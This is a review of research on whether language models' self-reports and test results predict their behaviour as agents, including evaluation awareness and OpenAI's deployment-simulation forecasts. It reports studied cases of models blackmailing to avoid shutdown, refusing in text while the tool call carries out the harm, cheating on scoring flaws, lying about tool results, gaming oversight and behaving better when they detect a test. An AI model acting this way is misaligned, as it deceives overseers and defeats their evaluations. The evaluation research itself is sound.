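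In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits and one on self-control. They then tested the models' behaviour with text versions of psychological tasks. In one, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Another tested whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed.

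About 24% of the associations between models' questionnaire scores for traits and their behaviour on tasks were statistically significant, more than the 5% that chance would usually produce. But only 52% of these went in the direction that research on people would predict, which is about what chance would produce. Instructing models to be agreeable greatly raised their questionnaire scores for agreeableness but barely changed how often they gave in to users. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. These results are good evidence against reading a model's questionnaire scores as if they came from a person. They are weaker evidence that the scores predict nothing, since a trait could consistently predict a model's behaviour in a direction that research on people would not suggest.

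Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. The models then chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. Overall, the chosen action conflicted with the stated value in just 14% to 19% of cases. The models' F1 scores were low, from about .18 to .56, but F1 here measured only how well the two tests matched on the values the models rejected, which were a minority.

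That gap is modest, and the "actions" were themselves sentences on a list. Neither of these 2025 studies tested an agent.

### Comparing answers with tool use

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 48 scenarios, each in two forms. In the first, the model read an instruction, such as to clean up a downloads folder, and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. It then chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In the second, it had to do the job itself with simulated tools.

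Every model checked with the user less often when it had to act than it had said it would. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% in its answers to 4.2% in its actions.

The drop may partly reflect the design, because the acting model never saw the proposed action and could choose a milder one that needed no permission. The question's wording also changed how often models chose to act, by 4.2 to 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent formats, depending on the model. The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit rules followed them almost perfectly, so an inability to follow rules does not explain the results.

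*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison for harmful requests. It tested five open models on 384 such requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first in ordinary chat and then with tools that could, for example, place a trade or change a grade. A program marked a tool call unsafe if the call broke any of 20 rules, for instance by leaving out a required approval.

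| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat | Unsafe tool call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column follows from the paper's other figures. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of requests in chat, and makes unsafe calls on a share *d* of those requests and a share *u* of all requests. Its rate of unsafe calls on the requests it doesn't refuse in chat is then (*u* − *rd*) / (1 − *r*). For Llama, this is (.289 − .760 × .229) / .240, or .48.

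A refusal in chat was therefore at least slightly informative for every model. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat, but for Qwen a refusal made little difference. Command R's low rates are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on just 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is flawed because the requests in the second test named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities.

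Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found, in each one, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. This is evidence against the idea that a model processes a question and a task in the same way. But restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The pattern therefore explains only part of the gap.

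A model's words and actions can conflict even within a single response. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found 219 cases in which a model refused in writing while its tool call carried out the forbidden action, even though its instructions stressed safety. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), 8.6% of 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. A tester who read only the text could have counted all of these cases as safe.

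### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-prediction directly. They ran 12 model versions on nine tests, including some with agents, and measured how often each behaved in a certain way under different conditions. In a test of sycophancy, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They compared these rates with several kinds of prediction:

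| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| About itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| About AI agents in general, from a description | .16 |
| About itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| About AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | .28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | .53 |

The models seem to have had a rough idea of how AI systems behave but no special knowledge of themselves. They also flattered themselves, as recruits who want to enlist tend to do on personality tests. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. These results count against both parts of the self-prediction premise, that models know what they would do and that they report it accurately.

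The correlations show whether a model can predict which conditions make it behave badly. A buyer comparing models might instead want to know which one behaves worst. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their behaviour and found an average correlation of .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, so unreliability cannot explain the low figure.

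Sometimes models' answers about what they would do vary too little to predict their behavior. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), all the models strongly committed to following the rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the commitment was present in every run, it could not be used to predict which runs would go wrong.

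Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want testers to place agents in realistic situations instead. That is sensible, but observing behaviour does not guarantee good prediction either. Blandfort and Pawar had new scenarios generated to resemble each test and measured what the models did in them. The correlation between test results and behaviour in the new scenarios averaged only .14, though it was .56 for a test of agents acting against their own organisation.

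### When answers did predict actions

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they chose one of two tasks and did it. A model was more likely to choose a task the higher it had rated that task relative to the other. The separate sessions make this result more convincing, because the model could not match an answer it had just given. But no option was embarrassing to admit to, which may have made accurate answers easier.

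Models can also report serious faults. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking a safety test on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) applies a similar check to self-reports. Models that had become harmful through extra training described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training corrected them. The results were clearer for models trained on trivia than for those trained on code.

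A developer could reasonably treat a model's admission of harmful tendencies as a warning, but a denial is much less informative because models tend to understate their faults and a deceptive model would have reason to hide them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's answers match its behaviour when the questions concern a specific behaviour, the context matters little, and the questions and the behavioural test are given in the same session. The last two conditions rarely hold for agents in deployment.

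### Does safety training on text carry over to agents?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a parallel argument about training. In the usual methods, people or other models compare two written answers to a short prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A model's having completed this training is evidence of how it will behave as an agent only if the good behaviour carries over to long tasks with tools.

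Much of the evidence shows trained models behaving badly as agents. In AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives models tools and harmful tasks, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out. In another study, agents from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of cases. These results show that text training is not enough to make models behave well as agents, but ruling out any effect would require comparing each model with a version that had not had the training.

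MacDiarmid and colleagues began with models that had learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks and had become misaligned more broadly, then applied standard safety training based on human feedback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that the models then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), up to 70% of the misalignment remained, which suggests that the training removed some of it.

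*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests more directly whether written refusals transfer to tool use. The researchers trained small open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the training data. They then tested whether the models would call a tool for 296 new harmful requests. In three combinations of model and training method, the refusals carried over to tool use and the models still handled the harmless test requests properly.

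The same method failed with other models. One produced garbled tool calls, and two stopped using tools even for harmless requests. A developer who counted only harmful actions might have mistaken these failures for safety. The experiment was a pilot that trained each model once, so its successes may not replicate.

Training on text can therefore carry over to agents, but a developer has to test each model on both harmful and harmless tasks. Training the model with tools should help, since this would be closer to the work it does as an agent. But customers can put the model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, and good behaviour in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

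## Models that recognise a test

A realistic test shows how an agent will behave in deployment only if the agent acts the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as recruits did when they faked their answers to personality questionnaires, or it may behave worse. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, but the term often covers three different things: recognising a test, mentioning it in the written reasoning that precedes an answer, and behaving differently because of it, which is the only one of the three that directly biases a score.

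Suppose a model believes it is being tested in a share *q* of test runs and a share *d* of real tasks. This belief causes it to misbehave at a rate *m*ₜ, compared with *m*ᵣ when it thinks the task is real. If the tasks are otherwise the same, then

rate in the test − rate in real use = (*q* − *d*)(*m*ₜ − *m*ᵣ)

For example, a model might recognise half of its tests and never mistake real work for a test. If it misbehaved 2% of the time when it thought it was being tested and 10% of the time when it did not, the tests would show 6%, although the rate in real use would be 10%. If believing it was being tested raised misbehaviour to 18%, the tests would show 14%. If the belief had no effect, the tests would show 10%, however often the model recognised them.

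### Measuring recognition

One way to measure whether models recognise a test is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test item as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives .5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored .83, compared with .92 for people.

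A model that can say, when asked, whether it is being tested may never consider the question while working. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore separates prompted awareness, which testers measure by questioning the model, from awareness that the model mentions unprompted.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models using 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the evaluator prompt from its activity on the user prompt, then averaged the differences to get a direction, *v*. The score for any new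 prompt is *a* · *v* / |*v*|, where *a* is the activity that prompt produces. A low score means that the activity resembles what the evaluator prompts produced.

At the best layer of each model, this score separated real conversations from honesty-test items with an AUC above .7. The conversations and test items also differ in style, so the score may partly reflect style.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. An AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test. The internal score barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation was below .19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for a random direction. A tester therefore can't assume that a model has failed to recognise a test because it never mentions one.

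When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the evaluator end of the direction, most of the models they tried mentioned tests more often. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes about tests, but they measured the wording of the answers, not how safely the model acted.

### How often models mention tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. During one experimental training run in the study, the share of samples in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Test awareness has since risen in other companies' models too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety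 tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo's tests of the model. Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

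Apollo's conclusion would be too strong if Astra recognised the test only in the half of samples where it said so. Its behaviour in the other half would then be a fair guide to real use. Even if it never misbehaved when aware of the test, its true rate of misbehaviour would be only about twice the measured rate, assuming the two halves contained similar tasks. The conclusion is more convincing if Astra often recognised tests without saying so. Transformer, a publication about AI, raises this possibility because Astra puts less of its thinking into words than its predecessors did.

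Anthropic has evidence that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes registers that it may be in a test without saying so. *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of part of the model's system card, reports that this happened in about 29% of audit transcripts, an estimate based on the model's internal activity.

Different measures of test awareness can also rank models differently. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model stated awareness more often than recent predecessors by one measure and less often by another, Petri, though Anthropic believed the Petri measure was wrong. Ulurmak and Kurban say any claim about awareness should state the test conditions, the number of samples and the scoring rule, and a rate means little without them.

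It also needs a comparison with real use. Some ordinary requests look like tests, such as when a customer asks an agent to solve a puzzle. If the same kinds of task appear in the test and in deployment, a model should suspect a test equally often in both. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that the test can then still represent deployment. In the formula above, *q* and *d* would be equal and the bias would be zero.

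### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave an early indication that a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Its researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

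This is a correlation, because the model decided which runs fell into each group. Differences in how carefully it reasoned could produce the gap even if believing the scenario was a test had no effect on the decision to blackmail. For example, half the runs might involve careful reasoning and half careless reasoning. If careful runs called the scenario a test 80% of the time and ended in blackmail 10% of the time, while careless runs called it a test 20% of the time and ended in blackmail 60% of the time, the blackmail rate would be 20% among runs that called it a test (.8 × 10% + .2 × 60%) and 50% among runs that called it real (.2 × 10% + .8 × 60%). The model might also have called the scenario real to fit a decision it had already reached.

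To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition directly. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, then ran the model through test scenarios again. In some cases, the model misbehaved more often. Because the researchers chose when to suppress the patterns, differences between careful and careless runs cannot explain the increase, so it is evidence that the model's ordinary scores were somewhat too favourable.

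The pattern that the researchers suppressed might carry general suspicion or caution as well as recognition of a test, and removing caution would make a model behave worse even if it had never suspected a test. Results from later models were mixed. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model. *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the same third-party summary, reports that suppression made Mythos Preview more willing to help people with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The model may have had few such tendencies to hide, or suppression may mainly have made it less suspicious of users. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

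A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make the effect of safety training harder to judge. *When AIs Scheme*, a blog post about the Apollo and OpenAI study, reports that training against scheming reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%, while stated awareness of being tested rose from about 2% to 4.5%. The study found causal evidence that awareness reduces covert actions, so it may account for some of the drop. But even if every newly aware sample would otherwise have contained a covert action, the increase in stated awareness would explain only about 2.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. Unstated awareness could explain more.

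### What the model thinks the test is for

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Some runs opened with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that results from one version may not apply to the next.

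The effect of recognising a test depends on what the model infers the testers want. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in real use at OpenAI. In the test, Respecting Warnings, an agent meets a barrier, such as a denied access request, and passes if it does not try to get round it. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

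All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. A developer who relied on the test would have overestimated how often the models ignored warnings.

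In many attempts, the model misjudged the purpose of the test. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The lower rate makes sense, since a model that mistakes a warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it.

These groups, like those in the blackmail study, depended on the models' own statements, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied the instructions. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference to their scores. Naming the correct objective shifted the scores substantially in one direction, and naming an incorrect one shifted them substantially in the other. Peralice's result may be compatible with this, because the added line said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at its purpose.

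This experiment is better evidence of causation than the difference between 61.3% and 22.8%, but it does not show how much of the gap between the test and real use comes from mistaken objectives. The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, so the test may have been harder. All six models also came from one company.

Telling a model that it may be monitored can have a similar effect. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. But choices between written options are weak evidence about how agents behave, and developers may monitor real use as well as tests.

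A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could also deliberately underperform on it, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for Astra's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which Astra acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. An AI monitor reads Astra's reasoning to decide which label applies. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor cannot establish causation, because it can detect that a thought about grading came before an action but not whether Astra would have acted differently without that thought.

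### Making tests more realistic

The obvious remedy is a test that the model cannot distinguish from real work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the responses of the tools. (OpenAI had earlier replayed user conversations in a similar way for GPT-5.4.)

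To check how realistic the results were, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and the replayed version of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose the replay 42.6% of the time, so it was right 57.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This is much closer to guessing than the AUC of .83 that Needham and colleagues found, since an AUC is also the chance of picking correctly from a random pair. However, the judges and materials were different.

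Astra nevertheless stated awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. OpenAI checked whether this could explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model stated awareness. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but the check could not exclude tasks in which Astra recognised the simulation without saying so.

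Even replayed tasks can contain clues that they are tests. A simulated tool may contradict what it returned earlier, or a folder may hold data that no real company would keep. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), more capable models notice such flaws more easily, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Developers would have to recheck a test's realism with each new model, including when they reuse the test to compare that model with an old one.

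Tests of serious misbehaviour can also be recognisable because the opportunity to misbehave looks suspicious. In deployment, an agent seldom finds an unguarded password beside an email about its own replacement. Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real incidents. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes building such tests after an internal model caused problems, and reports that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI also changed its monitoring and alignment training, which could have made production safer too, so the result is weaker evidence that the tests predict behaviour in deployment.

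Another approach is to test models on flaws that nobody planted. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments that peralice and colleagues designed for a cheating benchmark, but it did cheat on a programming task from an ordinary benchmark whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. One task is too few to establish a pattern, and peralice had raised the target score to make it harder to reach honestly. Still, the results suggest that a low rate of cheating on planted flaws may not carry over to accidental ones.

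More realistic tests also cannot show why a model's behaviour changes. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental dependence on test cues, where training has, for example, tied a behaviour to a particular style of prompt, from strategic dependence, where the model uses the cues to pursue different objectives in different settings. The two look identical within a test. Incidental dependence might make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, while a strategic model would try to look safe wherever it detected a test.

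The UK AI Security Institute could not rule out that its tests of Astra overstated the danger. The model took harmful actions in simulated settings, but it often considered that the settings might be simulated, and it may have acted this way only when it correctly recognised a simulation. However, the institute noted that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. A model that mistakes deployment for a test can therefore cause harm, and testers would miss that risk if they discounted every harmful action taken by a model that believed it was being tested.

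## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before release

OpenAI studied how well a safety test could predict the behaviour of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, which it released in March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of the model's misbehaviour with the responses ChatGPT users later received.

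### How deployment simulation works

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, replays old conversations with the new model:

1. Researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, in this case GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
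4. An AI grader with fixed instructions marks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a city's monthly rainfall and then wrote, "What's the average?" The simulation keeps both messages and GPT-5.2's first answer, and GPT-5.4 calculates the average. The simulation ends there because nobody knows how the user would have responded to the new reply. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

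The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The real rates came from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March. Even the most common misbehaviour, presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise, occurred in only 322 of every 100,000 replies.

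### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already tested its models for forbidden content with a set of difficult prompts. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that these prompts were built around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally, so failure rates on them do not represent failure rates in ordinary use. A developer might still hope that a model that fails on fewer of these prompts will also misbehave less often with customers.

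Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and the difficult prompts predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the nine categories that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the difficult prompts in two. The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective.

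The methods gave different results in only five of the 13 cases, and three of those concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show any change. OpenAI might be able to fix this fault in the older test with harder prompts. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The gap also narrows when small changes are included, to 20 correct out of 27 for the simulation and 16 for the difficult prompts.

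Another weakness of difficult prompts is that the failure rate on them has to be converted into a forecast of the real rate. For each category, the researchers fitted the line log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β* to data from three earlier models, where *x* is the failure rate on the prompts and *q* is the real rate, and used it to estimate the real rate for GPT-5.4. On prompts about non-violent crime, GPT-5.4's failure rate fell to 0.0%, which gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

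### The assumption that nothing will change

A developer can also forecast misbehaviour without running any test, by assuming the new model will behave like the old one. The table compares this forecast with the simulation's for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
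| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the three releases, forecast and real rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The forecasts did this well largely because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates correlate with the real ones at about .88, and GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with them almost as well, at about .87.

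Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter comparison before looking at the results. If a forecast is *p* and the real share of misbehaving replies is *q*, the forecast's penalty is −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]. The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher.

To see what chance could produce, the researchers flipped the signs of the categories' differences in all of the roughly one million possible combinations. In 66% of them, the simulation did at least as well as it had with the actual signs (*p* = .66). The study therefore does not support the claim that simulation beats the no-change assumption on average.

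A few categories decided this result, because the penalty gives more weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's success in forecasting lies about tools almost exactly offset its failure in forecasting fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, without which the two methods would have been nearly level.

OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. Where real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the no-change assumption did in 8 of 11 categories. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it selects cases where the no-change assumption was wrong. Before release, a developer can see only which changes the simulation predicts. The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 differ from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved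 in the predicted direction in five of them.

Harassment, one of the three failures, suggests that it is better to compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one than with the old model's real rate. The forecast of 36.5 was well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0, but a simulation of GPT-5.2 had given only 37.6, so the method was underestimating harassment for both models. Comparing the two simulations removes much of this bias and predicts almost no change, which is close to what happened. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of changes this way.

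### Changes to the forecasts after release

OpenAI was studying its own models and had an interest in a good result. Registering the forecasts and statistical tests in advance made it harder to pick favourable ones afterwards, but OpenAI also improved the simulation after releasing GPT-5.4 and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The researchers say nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

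| Forecasts | Better than "no change" | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 11 of 20 (*p* = .64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = .13) |
| Revised on 20 April | 12 of 20 (*p* = .20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = .006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = .66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = .047) |

Williams and colleagues published both corrections, although they made the simulation look worse. One fixed a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because the team made the corrections after seeing the results, they do not treat the final .047 as confirmation that simulation beats difficult prompts.

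Only the forecasts of 6 March could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not clearly beat either rival. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, provided nobody saw the outcomes early.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do this. Using the simulation, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Chance cannot explain a miss this large. In 200,000 replayed conversations, roughly the number OpenAI had collected from GPT-5.2, a rate of 35.2 would produce about 70 cases, while a rate of 1.7 would produce three or four.

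A forecast can fail because the replay does not work like the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. They could then split each error into two parts:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in the second replay) × (rate in the second replay / real rate)

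The first part measures the effect of changed conversations, since both replays use the same model and software. The second part measures the error caused by the replay itself. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the replay must account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking (21 / 2.5). The two errors can also offset each other, so a forecast may be accurate despite containing both.

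The researchers suspect the main problem was that their replay generated answers through different software from the live product. They say they have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible because the behaviour depends on a browser tool. OpenAI considers it good news because software is easier to correct than a wrong guess about what users will ask.

There is some evidence of improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced its real rates of forbidden content to within a median factor of 1.2. That check did not cover calculator hacking. OpenAI also could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. If the method keeps changing between releases, nobody can build a record of how well it predicts.

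Changes in conversations over time may become a bigger problem once the replay improves. Misbehaviour rates for a single model varied from week to week, and in the typical category this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next. Using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error. However, OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the cause of the variation is uncertain.

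### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Simulation may be better at revealing that a behaviour exists than at estimating how often it occurs. The researchers' automated audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem before release. However, this was a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test.

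An audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The researchers had predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000 replies, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times would be about 0.5%. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is still below 5%. But this reasoning depends on the audit detecting every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one success with calculator hacking does not establish that it does.

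### Whether the model noticed the simulation

The replayed conversations come from real users, so they should contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with purpose-built tests.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
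| Its reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in tests of alignment |
| Its reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The purpose-built tests were recognisable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests, often because the user was trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

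GPT-5.2's rate of test awareness was about the same in the simulation and in real use, so test awareness should have caused little bias in chat. The same may not be true for newer models or for agents, given GPT-6 Astra's results on replayed coding tasks.

Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, websites and other things that may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. In a trial with about 120,000 of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI used a model to simulate the tools and gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

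With all this help, a judge asked to pick the real version from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% without the help. This is a strong result against that judge, but the researchers had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator to fool it, while also trying to make the judge harder to fool, so a different judge might still spot the difference.

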